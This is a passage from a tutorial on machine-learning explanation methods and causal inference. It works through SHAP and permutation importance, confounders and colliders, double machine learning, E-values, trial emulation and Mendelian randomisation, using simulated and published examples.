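| Disagreement among all 60 networks | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Average probability of round-yellow, near-best networks (Mendel's rules give 0.25) | nearly 0.5 | 0.26 |

The labels added information about the parents that their appearance does not show. A round-yellow plant may be a hybrid with hidden wrinkled and green factors or a pure-bred plant with none. Crossed with a wrinkled-green plant, the hybrid produces all four types equally often, while the pure-bred plant produces only round-yellow seeds. Predicting the offspring of a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green parent therefore requires knowing the kind of cross. Another million offspring from crosses between hybrids would not distinguish the two accounts, because they would only confirm the 9:3:3:1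 ratio more precisely and both accounts predict it.

McCormick proves a general version of this. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of data but imply different answers to a question. Any method of analyzing the data will give each answer as often under one mechanism as under the other, so it must be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, however large the sample.

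The second condition added both the labels and the new crosses, so the simulation does not separate their effects. The networks in that condition had also trained on 1,200 offspring of the cross they had to predict, so the fall in disagreement is unsurprising. The result is consistent with McCormick's argument that progress on such questions requires a different kind of data, or an explicit assumption that rules out one of the mechanisms.

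### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

According to Van Aalst and colleagues, disagreement among models that fit well is strong evidence that the data don't determine the answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that they do, because all the models may share the same wrong structure.

The peas illustrate the second half of this rule. Without labels, a near-best network typically differed from the average network by a total of 0.095 across the four probabilities. But the average network gave round-yellow a probability of nearly 0.5 instead of 0.25, so its total error was about 0.5 or more. Judging the near-best networks' error by how much they disagreed would have underestimated it about fivefold.

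Models can also share a mistake because they share an input. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure. A regression that adjusted for the right variable recovered the fall in pressure. Another regression also included a collider, a variable affected by one unrecorded cause of the dose and one unrecorded cause of the pressure. This second regression explained far more of the variation in blood pressure but predicted that the drug would raise it. Retraining a model on those inputs with many different seeds would probably give the same wrong sign each time. Keeping only the models with the best scores would discard the correct regression, so it is safer to apply the accuracy threshold separately to each set of inputs.

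Disagreement between equally accurate models is easy to overinterpret too. Del Giudice discusses a study of brain scans by Sanchis-Segura and colleagues, in which five classifiers told men from women with 86% to 90% accuracy but relied on different brain regions. The researchers took this as evidence against typical male and female patterns of brain structure. Del Giudice replies that models with many redundant inputs would disagree in this way even if the underlying difference were perfectly stable, and points to the same mistake in arguments about whether each emotion has its own pattern of brain activity. In both cases, the disagreement does not help to decide whether the patterns exist.

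Disagreement between two models does help researchers choose an experiment. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proposes taking two models that fit the observations equally well and searching for the cheapest intervention on which their predictions differ. The linear models above, for example, would make different predictions if x2 were raised while x1 was held fixed.

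### What importance scores compute

Forests and neural networks have no coefficients to compare, so analysts use explanation methods to work out how much a model relies on each input. The ridge model with a penalty of 0.1 helps show what these methods compute, because we know that it predicts 0.725·x1 + 0.225·x2 and that y depends only on x1.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one input among the cases, which breaks its connection with everything else. In the ridge model, shuffling x1 raises the squared error by 1.16 and shuffling x2 raises it by 0.11. Shuffling also creates cases that rarely occur, such as a very high x1 with a very low x2, and a complicated model's predictions for these cases may be meaningless. One remedy is to shuffle each input only among cases with similar values of the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via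 Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this can greatly understate the importance of correlated inputs. In the ridge model, the restricted shuffling reduces the score of x1 from 1.16 to 0.28 and the score of x2 to zero. Zero is correct for x2 here because x2 adds no information about y once x1 is known. The score would not be zero if an unrecorded common cause connected x2 with y.

SHAP, the most widely used method, takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The method is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

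*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that in a linear model with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is its coefficient times how far the input is from its mean. If x2 is two units above its mean, its SHAP value is 0.225 × 2 = 0.45. This correctly describes the model, whose prediction is 0.45 higher than it would be with x2 at its mean, but it does not describe the real effect of x2, because y would be the same.

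When inputs are correlated, the result depends on how the calculation fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed. Interventional SHAP draws them independently of the known inputs, so x2 still gets 0.45. Conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given the known ones. If x2 is 2 and x1 is 1.8, the value expected from that x2, revealing x2 first raises the expected prediction by 1.755, because a high x2 suggests a high x1. Revealing it second adds only 0.086. The average is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1. Even for a perfect model that predicts y = x1 and ignores x2, conditional SHAP would credit each input with 0.90.

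*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes interventional SHAP, which it calls marginal, as true to the model, and conditional SHAP as true to the data. The name "interventional" can mislead because the intervention changes only the numbers fed into the model, not the patient or customer they describe.

The average conditional effect, which Pichler and Hartig used to compare algorithms, is the average slope of the model's prediction as one input changes and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, it equals the input's coefficient. Permutation importance depends on how much an input varies, so an input with a strong effect gets a low score if its value is nearly the same for everyone. The average conditional effect avoids this, but it can hide an effect that changes direction. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, the negative slope at low pressure and the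 positive slope at high pressure may cancel out.

| Method | What it measures | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | Change in y per unit | 1 | 0 |
| Average conditional effect | Change in the prediction per unit | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| Permutation among similar cases | Rise in squared error | 0.28 | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP (x1 = 1.8, x2 = 2) | Share of one prediction | 1.31 | 0.45 |
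| Conditional SHAP (same case) | Share of one prediction | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The rows use different units, so scores can only be compared within a row. A research paper that reports x2 as "important" could have used any of these methods except permutation among similar cases, which gives x2 a score of zero.

### Rankings that change when somebody retrains the model

Published studies often rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP value. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that such rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, meaning that retraining the model could change which of two inputs came first. In one of their examples, a credit model uses a person's income and debt-to-income ratio, and across 20 retrainings SHAP can rank each first about half the time. A lender who has to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal would then give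 a different reason depending on the random seed.

They also proved that a better ranking method cannot avoid this. When two correlated inputs are interchangeable, some equally accurate models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change from one model to another, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about some of them. The only way around this is to declare the two inputs tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

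How evenly a model divides importance between two correlated, equally informative inputs depends on the algorithm. In boosted trees, the input that the first tree happens to use gets up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is up to about 5 times as much. A lasso may assign all the importance to one input, while a random forest with many trees divides it almost evenly.

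Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. This is better than reporting one model's ranking, but averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share. For example, refitting the ridge model on large samples from the same population would give x2 a coefficient of about 0.225 every time.

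Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, calculate an input's importance in every near-best model of a chosen type and report the range. To account for unrecorded variables, the analyst states how inaccurate the true relationship could look without them. The method then widens its set of acceptable models to match, which widens the range of importance.

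In their loan-applicant example, the range excludes zero when the only input is the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance, so that input appears to matter. As the researchers add other known risk factors, the range comes to include zero. A general risk score remains important throughout. If the analyst's allowance is large enough, the range contains the true importance with high probability. But the analyst cannot tell from the recorded data whether it is large enough, and importance here still means usefulness for prediction.

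### A customer-retention example

A simulation in the SHAP software's documentation shows how these problems combine. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained boosted trees to predict who would renew. The model received eight inputs, which did not include how much a customer needed the product or how many bugs the customer had run into, although both also affected renewal. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP values with the true effects.

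SHAP ranked discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs as the three most important inputs. All three are misleading as guides to action.

| Input | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often | None with these data |
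| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less | None with these data |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | The company spends more on frequent users and after recent upgrades | Adjust for usage and upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Calls lead to other interactions, which take part of the credit | Remove interactions from the model |
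| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference, since it is unrelated to the other variables | None needed |

Advertising spending is a case of causal spillover. It depends only on how much customers use the product and how recently they upgraded, and the model received both as inputs. Boosted trees favour simple models, so they use spending, which summarises these two real causes in one number, instead of the causes themselves. Because both causes are in the data, a causal estimator can separate their effects from that of advertising. Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning, which the next section explains, and found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85).

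The same estimator failed for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for every other recorded input, because customers' need for the product was not recorded. The software can group inputs that carry overlapping information, which provides a useful warning about advertising spending. But discounts and reported bugs look fairly independent of the other inputs, so the grouping gives no warning about them.

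Comparing equally accurate models would probably separate the two cases in the same way. A model without advertising spending should predict almost as well as one with it, which would show that the importance given to advertising could have been assigned to other inputs. But models trained on the recorded inputs would very likely all show discounts reducing renewals, and all of them would be wrong. An analyst who trusted that agreement would advise the company to stop offering discounts, and stopping them would slightly reduce renewals.

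Dillon and colleagues suggest that when it is unclear whether to adjust for a variable, adjusting is generally safer, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or divide real effects, while missing adjustment tends to produce false ones. This is reasonable for most of their inputs, but in the blood-pressure simulation, adjusting for a collider made a helpful drug seem harmful.

### When an explanation can support a claim about the world

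Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanation methods can nevertheless help scientists learn about the world. Each part of a traditional scientific model represents something, as the masses do in Newton's law of gravity, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't. But in theory, a whole network trained to minimise squared error approaches the average outcome for each combination of inputs, and that average is a fact about the population.

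They illustrate this with real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics. A straight-line model using only the Portuguese grade has a squared error of 16.0, compared with 8.9 for a neural network using all the recorded attributes. To answer her question with the network, Laura averages its predictions over pupils who have the same Portuguese grade. She then repeats the analysis with retrained networks and resampled pupils to see how much the resulting curve changes. It hardly changes for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20, but the uncertainty is large outside that range, where there are few pupils.

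This kind of inference requires a model that predicts well. The question must be answerable from the ideal predictor, perhaps combined with knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, because a trained model can only approximate that predictor. Any artificial cases the method uses must be realistic, and shuffling correlated inputs freely can produce unrealistic ones. The scientist also has to estimate the uncertainty from both training and the explanation method.

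Freiesleben and colleagues admit that their intervals for total uncertainty assume the algorithm would find the ideal predictor on average over many training samples, which nobody can test. Pichler and Hartig's results make that assumption doubtful for common algorithms when inputs are correlated. Retraining shows how much models vary around their average, but not how far that average is from the truth.

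Even when all these conditions hold, the result is an association. Laura learns what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given Portuguese grade, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve it. Freiesleben and colleagues list special cases that allow a causal reading. In one, the inputs cause the outcome and are causally independent of each other, which is roughly true of the economy in the retention example. In another, the other inputs form an adjustment set that meets the back-door criterion. The analyst can then set the input to a chosen value for every case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions. Repeating this for several values gives a partial dependence plot, which shows the causal effect if the model is also the ideal predictor.

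Both requirements matter. In the ridge example, x1 is an adjustment set for the effect of x2, so the ideal predictor would give a flat line. The ridge model's line has a slope of 0.225 because its penalty keeps it from being the ideal predictor. With enough data, removing the penalty would fix this. For discounts in the retention example, even the ideal predictor gives the wrong answer, because the customer's need for the product is missing from the inputs.

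## Estimating a causal effect from observational data

A model's predictions can give a causal effect if the inputs other than the cause being studied form an adjustment set, but the model's accuracy does not show whether they do. So before fitting a model, the analyst has to state the intervention and write down which variables they assume affect which others. Those assumptions determine whether the effect can be estimated from the data and which variables to hold fixed. After fitting the model, the analyst can ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the estimate.

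### What observational data leave undecided

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a system into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we can infer about Y from observing X. Doing covers what would happen to Y if somebody set X. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the treatment. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every system the answers in one layer do not determine the answers in the next. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over possible systems has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to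 some intervention.

Confounding can hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the patients take a treatment, half survive, and the two are unrelated in the data. The treatment may do nothing, but the same data could also come from a treatment that saves some patients. Suppose two hidden coin flips determine whether each patient survives. Patients whose first coin lands heads survive with or without the treatment, those with tails then heads survive only with it, and those with two tails die either way. If patients take the treatment only when their coins match, the ones it would save never take it. The data then show no association, even though treating everybody would raise survival from 50% to 75%.

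Observational data can support causal conclusions, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but only when combined with assumptions about the system. A causal question is identified when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer.

### Stating the intervention

"Asthma lowers the risk of death" is a hard claim to test, partly because it is unclear how an experiment would change whether someone has asthma. One way to get a clearer question is to describe the ideal trial, including who would take part, what each group would receive, which outcome matters, and over what period. For the pneumonia team, that trial would have assigned low-risk adults to treatment at home or in hospital and counted the deaths in each group.

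We cannot answer this question from the pneumonia records, because they include nobody whom doctors treated at home. Any estimate from observational data needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of each treatment. Without overlap, a model can only extrapolate. The earlier X, Y, Z example does have overlap, because 100 of the 500 people with Z lacked X and 100 of the 500 people without Z had X.

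### Drawing the graph and choosing what to hold fixed

A causal graph has a point for every relevant variable, including unrecorded ones, and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one. Researchers draw the arrows mostly from knowledge of the subject, although some algorithms can infer part of a graph from data. Van Aalst and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can exclude the true structure without any sign of the mistake in the data.

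X and Y may be associated because X affects Y, or because of a back-door path, a route between them that begins with an arrow pointing into X. In the worked example, Z affects both X and Y, which gives the path X ← Z → Y. Holding Z fixed blocks this path, but holding a collider fixed opens a path that was closed. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is an adjustment set if it contains nothing that X affects and holding it fixed blocks every back-door path. Effects of X are excluded because they include the steps between X and Y. A history of asthma, for example, affected survival partly through intensive care, so holding intensive care fixed would remove part of the effect.

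Once the analyst has an adjustment set Z, the back-door adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = sum over z of P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In the example, half the population has Z, and Y occurs in 60% of people with Z and 10% of people without it, whether or not they have X. Setting X to "present" or "absent" therefore gives the same probability of Y, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. The ordinary comparison gives 50% for people with X and 20% for people without it because it weights the same two rates by how common Z is in each group (80% and 20%).

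Adjustment does not always require a record of the common cause itself. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary disease to which a quarter of people have a natural resistance. Nearly all the resistant people, and nobody else, develop high blood pressure. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with that symptom and to 10% of the others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Nobody records resistance, but it influences the prescription only through the symptom, so the symptom alone is an adjustment set. Their figures imply these survival rates:

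| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Patients without the symptom | 76% | 1.6% | 31% |
| Everyone, as observed | | 74% | 32% |
| Everyone, adjusted for the symptom | | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks excellent from the observed rates, but giving it to everybody instead of nobody would cut survival from 40% to 25%. The doctors were still right to prescribe it mainly to patients with the symptom, who do better with it. Whether the drug is harmful depends on which patients would receive it.

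### Why the best-fitting inputs can be the wrong ones

Analysts who build predictive models usually keep any input that improves the fit. Van Aalst and colleagues fitted linear regressions with different inputs to simulated blood-pressure data, and this practice made a helpful drug look harmful because of the causal relationships among the variables. The dose lowers blood pressure, but a recorded variable, B, affects the dose and shares an unrecorded cause with blood pressure, which creates a back-door path through B. Another recorded variable, C, is a collider.

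| Inputs | Predicted effect of a higher dose |
|---|---|
| Dose only | Pressure rises (wrong) |
| Dose and B | Pressure falls (correct) |
| All recorded variables, including C | Pressure rises (wrong, although this regression fits best) |

C improves the fit because it carries information about a hidden cause of the pressure. But once the regression holds C fixed, that hidden cause becomes associated with the dose, and its effect is wrongly included in the estimated dose effect. The researchers then put the fitted dose effects into a simple mechanical model of blood flow and simulated a sudden increase in the dose. When the regression had used the correct inputs, the simulated pressure followed its true course, but when it had included the collider C, the simulated pressure rose. Someone who saw only the sensible equations for blood flow could easily have taken them as support for the wrong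 dose effect they contained.

Pichler and Hartig simulated a study of lung cancer in which smoking and diet are correlated because an unrecorded factor, lack of money, influences both, and lung volume is a collider. They trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to predict cancer, once from all three inputs and once from smoking and diet alone. The models with all three inputs predicted slightly better in a second observational study. But in a simulated randomised trial, where the investigators controlled the participants' lung volume and finances, the models without lung volume did better, because the collider had distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Even without lung volume, the random forest did not separate the effects of smoking and diet, a case of the causal spillover described earlier.

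This seems to conflict with Nastl and Hardt's finding that predictors with all available inputs stayed more accurate in new settings than those with only causally chosen inputs. The results probably differ because a new setting leaves most relations among the inputs unchanged, whereas the simulated trial deliberately broke some of them. Choosing inputs causally helps when somebody intervenes and may slightly reduce accuracy otherwise.

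### Double machine learning

With one yes-or-no variable to adjust for, the adjustment formula needs only a small table. With 200 variables, most combinations never occur in the data, so the analyst needs a model that generalises across them. Machine-learning models are good at this, but the penalties that make them good can distort the effect of X. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, call this regularisation bias and propose a way to remove most of it. In the simplest version, they assume that

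Y = θ·X + g(Z) + noise

X = m(Z) + noise

where θ is the effect of X, Z stands for all the adjustment variables, and g and m can be functions of almost any shape. The estimate then takes these steps:

1. The analyst divides the cases into, say, five groups and sets one aside.
2. On the other four, they train one model to predict Y from Z and another to predict X from Z.
3. For each case in the group set aside, they subtract the predicted Y from the actual Y and the predicted X from the actual X. The remainders, or residuals, are the parts of Y and X that Z does not predict.
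4. They repeat this with each group in turn, so that every case gets residuals from models that never trained on it.
5. They fit a straight line to the residuals of Y against the residuals of X. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

Rotating the groups is called cross-fitting. It matters because a flexible model partly fits the noise in its training cases, which makes its residuals for those cases misleading. Chernozhukov and colleagues show this with a deliberately overfitted model. Their estimates are well away from the true value without cross-fitting but centre on it when cross-fitting is used.

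Double machine learning reduces the error in the earlier ridge example, where y equals x1 and x2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gave x2 an effect of 0.225. Suppose x2 is the treatment, x1 is the adjustment variable, and both predictions use ridge regression with the same penalty. The coefficient on x1 is 0.909 instead of 1 when predicting y, and 0.818 instead of 0.9 when predicting x2. Regressing the residuals of y on the residuals of x2 then gives x2 an effect of only 0.038. This error equals the product of the two coefficient errors, 0.091 × 0.082, divided by the variance of the treatment residual, 0.197. Because the coefficient errors are multiplied, the estimate improves quickly as the predictions improve. With a penalty of 0.01, ordinary ridge regression still gives x2 an effect of 0.043, while double machine learning gives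 0.0005.

The same multiplication lets the method work with slow learners. Suppose that with 10,000 cases each prediction model is off by about 0.06. If one such error passes directly into the estimate, the resulting bias is several times larger than the sampling noise, which is roughly 0.01. With double machine learning, the bias is closer to 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.004. With ordinary unpenalised regression, fitting residual to residual gives exactly the same coefficient as putting X and Z in one regression, so there is nothing to correct.

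Double machine learning cannot correct for unmeasured confounding. In the X, Y, Z example, if Z is recorded, the residuals of X and Y are unrelated and the slope is correctly zero. If Z is not recorded, the slope is 0.30, and a million cases would only narrow the interval around that wrong number. This is why the method corrected the estimate for advertising in the customer-retention example but not the one for discounts. It also adjusts for every variable the analyst supplies as a control, so including a collider will bias the estimate too.

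The theory also assumes that the prediction models are accurate enough, but in practice an off-the-shelf algorithm may not be, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*. They reanalysed a study of how pay affects the speed at which workers take up jobs on the online platform MTurk, where the adjustment variables included the text of the job descriptions. Different reasonable algorithms gave estimates far enough apart to change the economic conclusion. Estimates also vary somewhat with how the data are randomly divided into groups. An estimate from a single algorithm and a single split is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

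### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can seldom show that the graph includes every confounder, but can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2016, does this for a risk ratio, the risk of Y with X divided by the risk without it. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

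E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If nobody had recorded Z in the example, the risk ratio would be 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5, and the E-value would be 2.5 + √3.75, or about 4.4. A hidden confounder could produce the whole association if it were 4.4 times as common among people with X as among people without it and also multiplied the risk of Y by 4.4, but not if both of those ratios were smaller.

Z does produce the whole association, and its ratios are 4 to X and 6 to Y. The 4 is below the E-value of 4.4, but the 6 is high enough to compensate. A confounder with ratios a and b can produce a risk ratio of up to a × b ÷ (a + b − 1), which for 4 and 6 is 2.67. The E-value is the minimum ratio needed when a confounder is tied equally strongly to X and Y, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a suspected confounder because one of its ratios is lower.

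The Spanish meta-analysis of asthma and COVID-19 is more vulnerable to confounding. It found that patients with asthma had 0.78 times the odds of dying of patients without it. Inverting this ratio, which is the tutorial's rule for values below 1, gives 1.28 and an E-value of about 1.9 if fewer than 15% of patients died. If deaths were more common, taking the square root of the odds ratio before inverting it lowers the E-value to about 1.5. Age could easily be that strong a confounder if the underlying studies did not fully account for it. The E-value covers only confounding, so selective admission is a separate concern.

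Researchers sometimes misuse E-values, as VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) acknowledge in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, but more often they don't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. The paper cites a survey in which 52 of 69 comparison papers, drawn from journals that had published E-values, did not discuss it.

### How the estimates compare with experiments

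The most direct way to judge these methods is to apply them where a randomised experiment has already given the answer. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) does this with 663 Facebook advertising experiments, which contain about 7.9 billion observations. Each experiment had randomly assigned users to a control group or to a group eligible to see an advertisement. To imitate an analyst without an experiment, the researchers ignored the control groups and compared eligible users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who did not, adjusting for differences using more than 5,000 recorded features. They tried double machine learning and propensity score matching, an older method that compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of the outcome among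 people who saw it.

| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, and in roughly four cases out of five its estimate was closer to the experimental one than an unadjusted comparison was. But the estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one about three quarters of the time, and it typically made the advertisements look several times as effective as they were.

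Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook's automated auction chooses who sees an advertisement, using details about the user and the moment that Facebook does not store for later analysis. The researchers had the platform's own estimates of how likely users were to respond, but these were not enough to correct the errors. Estimates of the advertisements' effects were better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before.

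Results for prescription drugs are more encouraging. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team defined the patients, treatments and outcomes as closely to the original as the records allowed, and registered the plan before analysing any results. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. To check for leftover bias, they also analysed outcomes for which the drug's effect, or lack of one, was already well known. The correlation between the trial results and the results from the records was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though the team devised that division after the fact.

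Individual trials varied a good deal. The hazard ratios below compare how fast the outcome occurs in patients on the tested drug and in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 means the tested drug does better.

| Trial | Condition | Randomised trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
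| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

For LEADER and HORIZON-PFT, adjustment removed most of a large bias. For ONTARGET, it removed about half of the bias and left an apparent benefit that was not seen in the trial. For IMPACT, the adjusted estimate suggests harm from a drug that helped patients in the trial. For PARADIGM-HF, adjustment moved the estimate further from the trial's.

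Some of these gaps have causes other than confounding. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, a follow-up analysis of 29 of the 32 pairs, traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials that insurance records reproduce badly. Some treatments began in hospital, which claims data do not capture. Some trials took patients off existing medicines at the start, which is unusual in ordinary care. Some drugs took a long time to work. In such cases the trial and the records may both give correct estimates, but for slightly different interventions.

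The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials whose main confounders appear in insurance data, so its results are probably close to the best one can expect. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, covers 106 pairs from 49 studies, nearly all about drugs. The correlation between observational and trial estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study imitated the trial most closely. On average, the observational estimates were almost the same size as the trials' (ratio 0.97), but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92, but in 17.6% of pairs the two estimates differed significantly and pointed in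 opposite directions.

The contrast between drugs and advertisements suggests asking who or what set the value of X in each case, and whether the data include the information used to set it. A doctor choosing between two established drugs for the same condition may rely largely on facts that reach the patient's records. An ad auction that selects people for their expected response uses information that disappears within seconds. If a trial of a related question exists, an analyst can also test the method against it. Wang and colleagues describe researchers who imitate a good trial, check that their estimate matches its result, and only then apply the same design to patients the trial left out, such as older or pregnant people.

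## Genetic variants, changed settings and causal discovery algorithms

Adjustment did badly with the Facebook advertisements because nobody had stored the information used to decide who saw them. Analysts often lack such information, and sometimes they don't know the causal graph either. Each method below replaces the assumption that every confounder was recorded with a different assumption, which may or may not be more plausible. The data don't always show when that assumption is wrong.

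### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes X, shares no causes with Y, and affects Y only through X. If these conditions hold, an association between the instrument and Y can only come from an effect of X on Y, even when hidden confounders also connect X and Y. The size of the effect is the ratio of two differences:

effect of X on Y = difference in Y between values of the instrument ÷ difference in X between values of the instrument

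The worked example in the first section ended with two populations that had identical records. In one, an unrecorded Z produced the whole association between X and Y, and in the other, X raised the chance of Y from 20% to 50%. Suppose everyone in both populations lacked a certain genetic variant, and that carriers of the variant are 10 percentage points more likely to have X, whether or not they have Z.

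| | Without the variant | With the variant | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with X | 50% | 60% | |
| Share with Y, if Z produces the association | 35% | 35% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 |
| Share with Y, if X causes Y | 35% | 38% | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 |

The ratio is correct in both populations even though nobody measured Z, but estimating it takes far more data than an ordinary comparison. With 1,000 carriers and 1,000 non-carriers, the 3-point difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so a study could easily miss it. With 10,000 of each, it is about 4.4 times its standard error. If the effect of X varies between people, the ratio applies to the people whose X the variant changes, and they may not be typical.

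The condition that usually causes trouble is that the instrument must affect Y only through X. Suppose X has no effect on Y, but the variant raises X by 10 points and, by another route, raises the chance of Y by 1 point. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, although the true effect is 0. If the variant raised X by only 2 points, the ratio would be 0.5. A weaker instrument makes this error larger, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

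Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so inheriting a variant is a little like being randomly assigned to a group in a trial. A person's later habits and illnesses cannot change which variants they inherited. Ancestry can still confound the comparison, because some populations differ in how common both a variant and a disease are, so researchers usually compare people of similar ancestry.

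### HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

HDL cholesterol is the cholesterol that high-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, so it is a useful input for models that predict heart disease. According to *CANHEART*, the odds of a heart attack in observational studies were 0.62 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in HDL cholesterol.

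Voight and colleagues tested whether the association is causal. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* recounts that they first used a variant in the LIPG gene to compare 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. About 2.6% of people carry the variant. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* reports that it raises HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations and leaves LDL cholesterol and triglycerides, two other blood fats, unchanged. If HDL cholesterol protected people as much as the observational studies implied, with each standard deviation multiplying the odds of a heart attack by 0.62, carriers' odds would be 0.62 to the power 0.29, or 0.87, times those of non-carriers.

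The odds ratio was 0.99. Odds ratios multiply, so the ratio estimate uses their logarithms. Dividing −0.010 by 0.29 gives −0.035, or an odds ratio of 0.97 per standard deviation. The 95% interval for the carriers was 0.88 to 1.11, or roughly 0.64 to 1.43 per standard deviation. That only just excludes 0.62, so this variant alone was not overwhelming evidence. Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants into a score and tested it in 12,482 heart attack patients and 41,331 other people. The table compares the results per standard deviation with those for LDL cholesterol.

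| | Observational odds ratio | Genetic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The LDL row makes the HDL row much more convincing because it shows that the same method can detect a harmful blood fat. The genetic effect of LDL may be larger than the observational one because a variant affects LDL for a lifetime, while a blood test measures it at a single moment. The HDL interval is still compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as the observational studies suggested.

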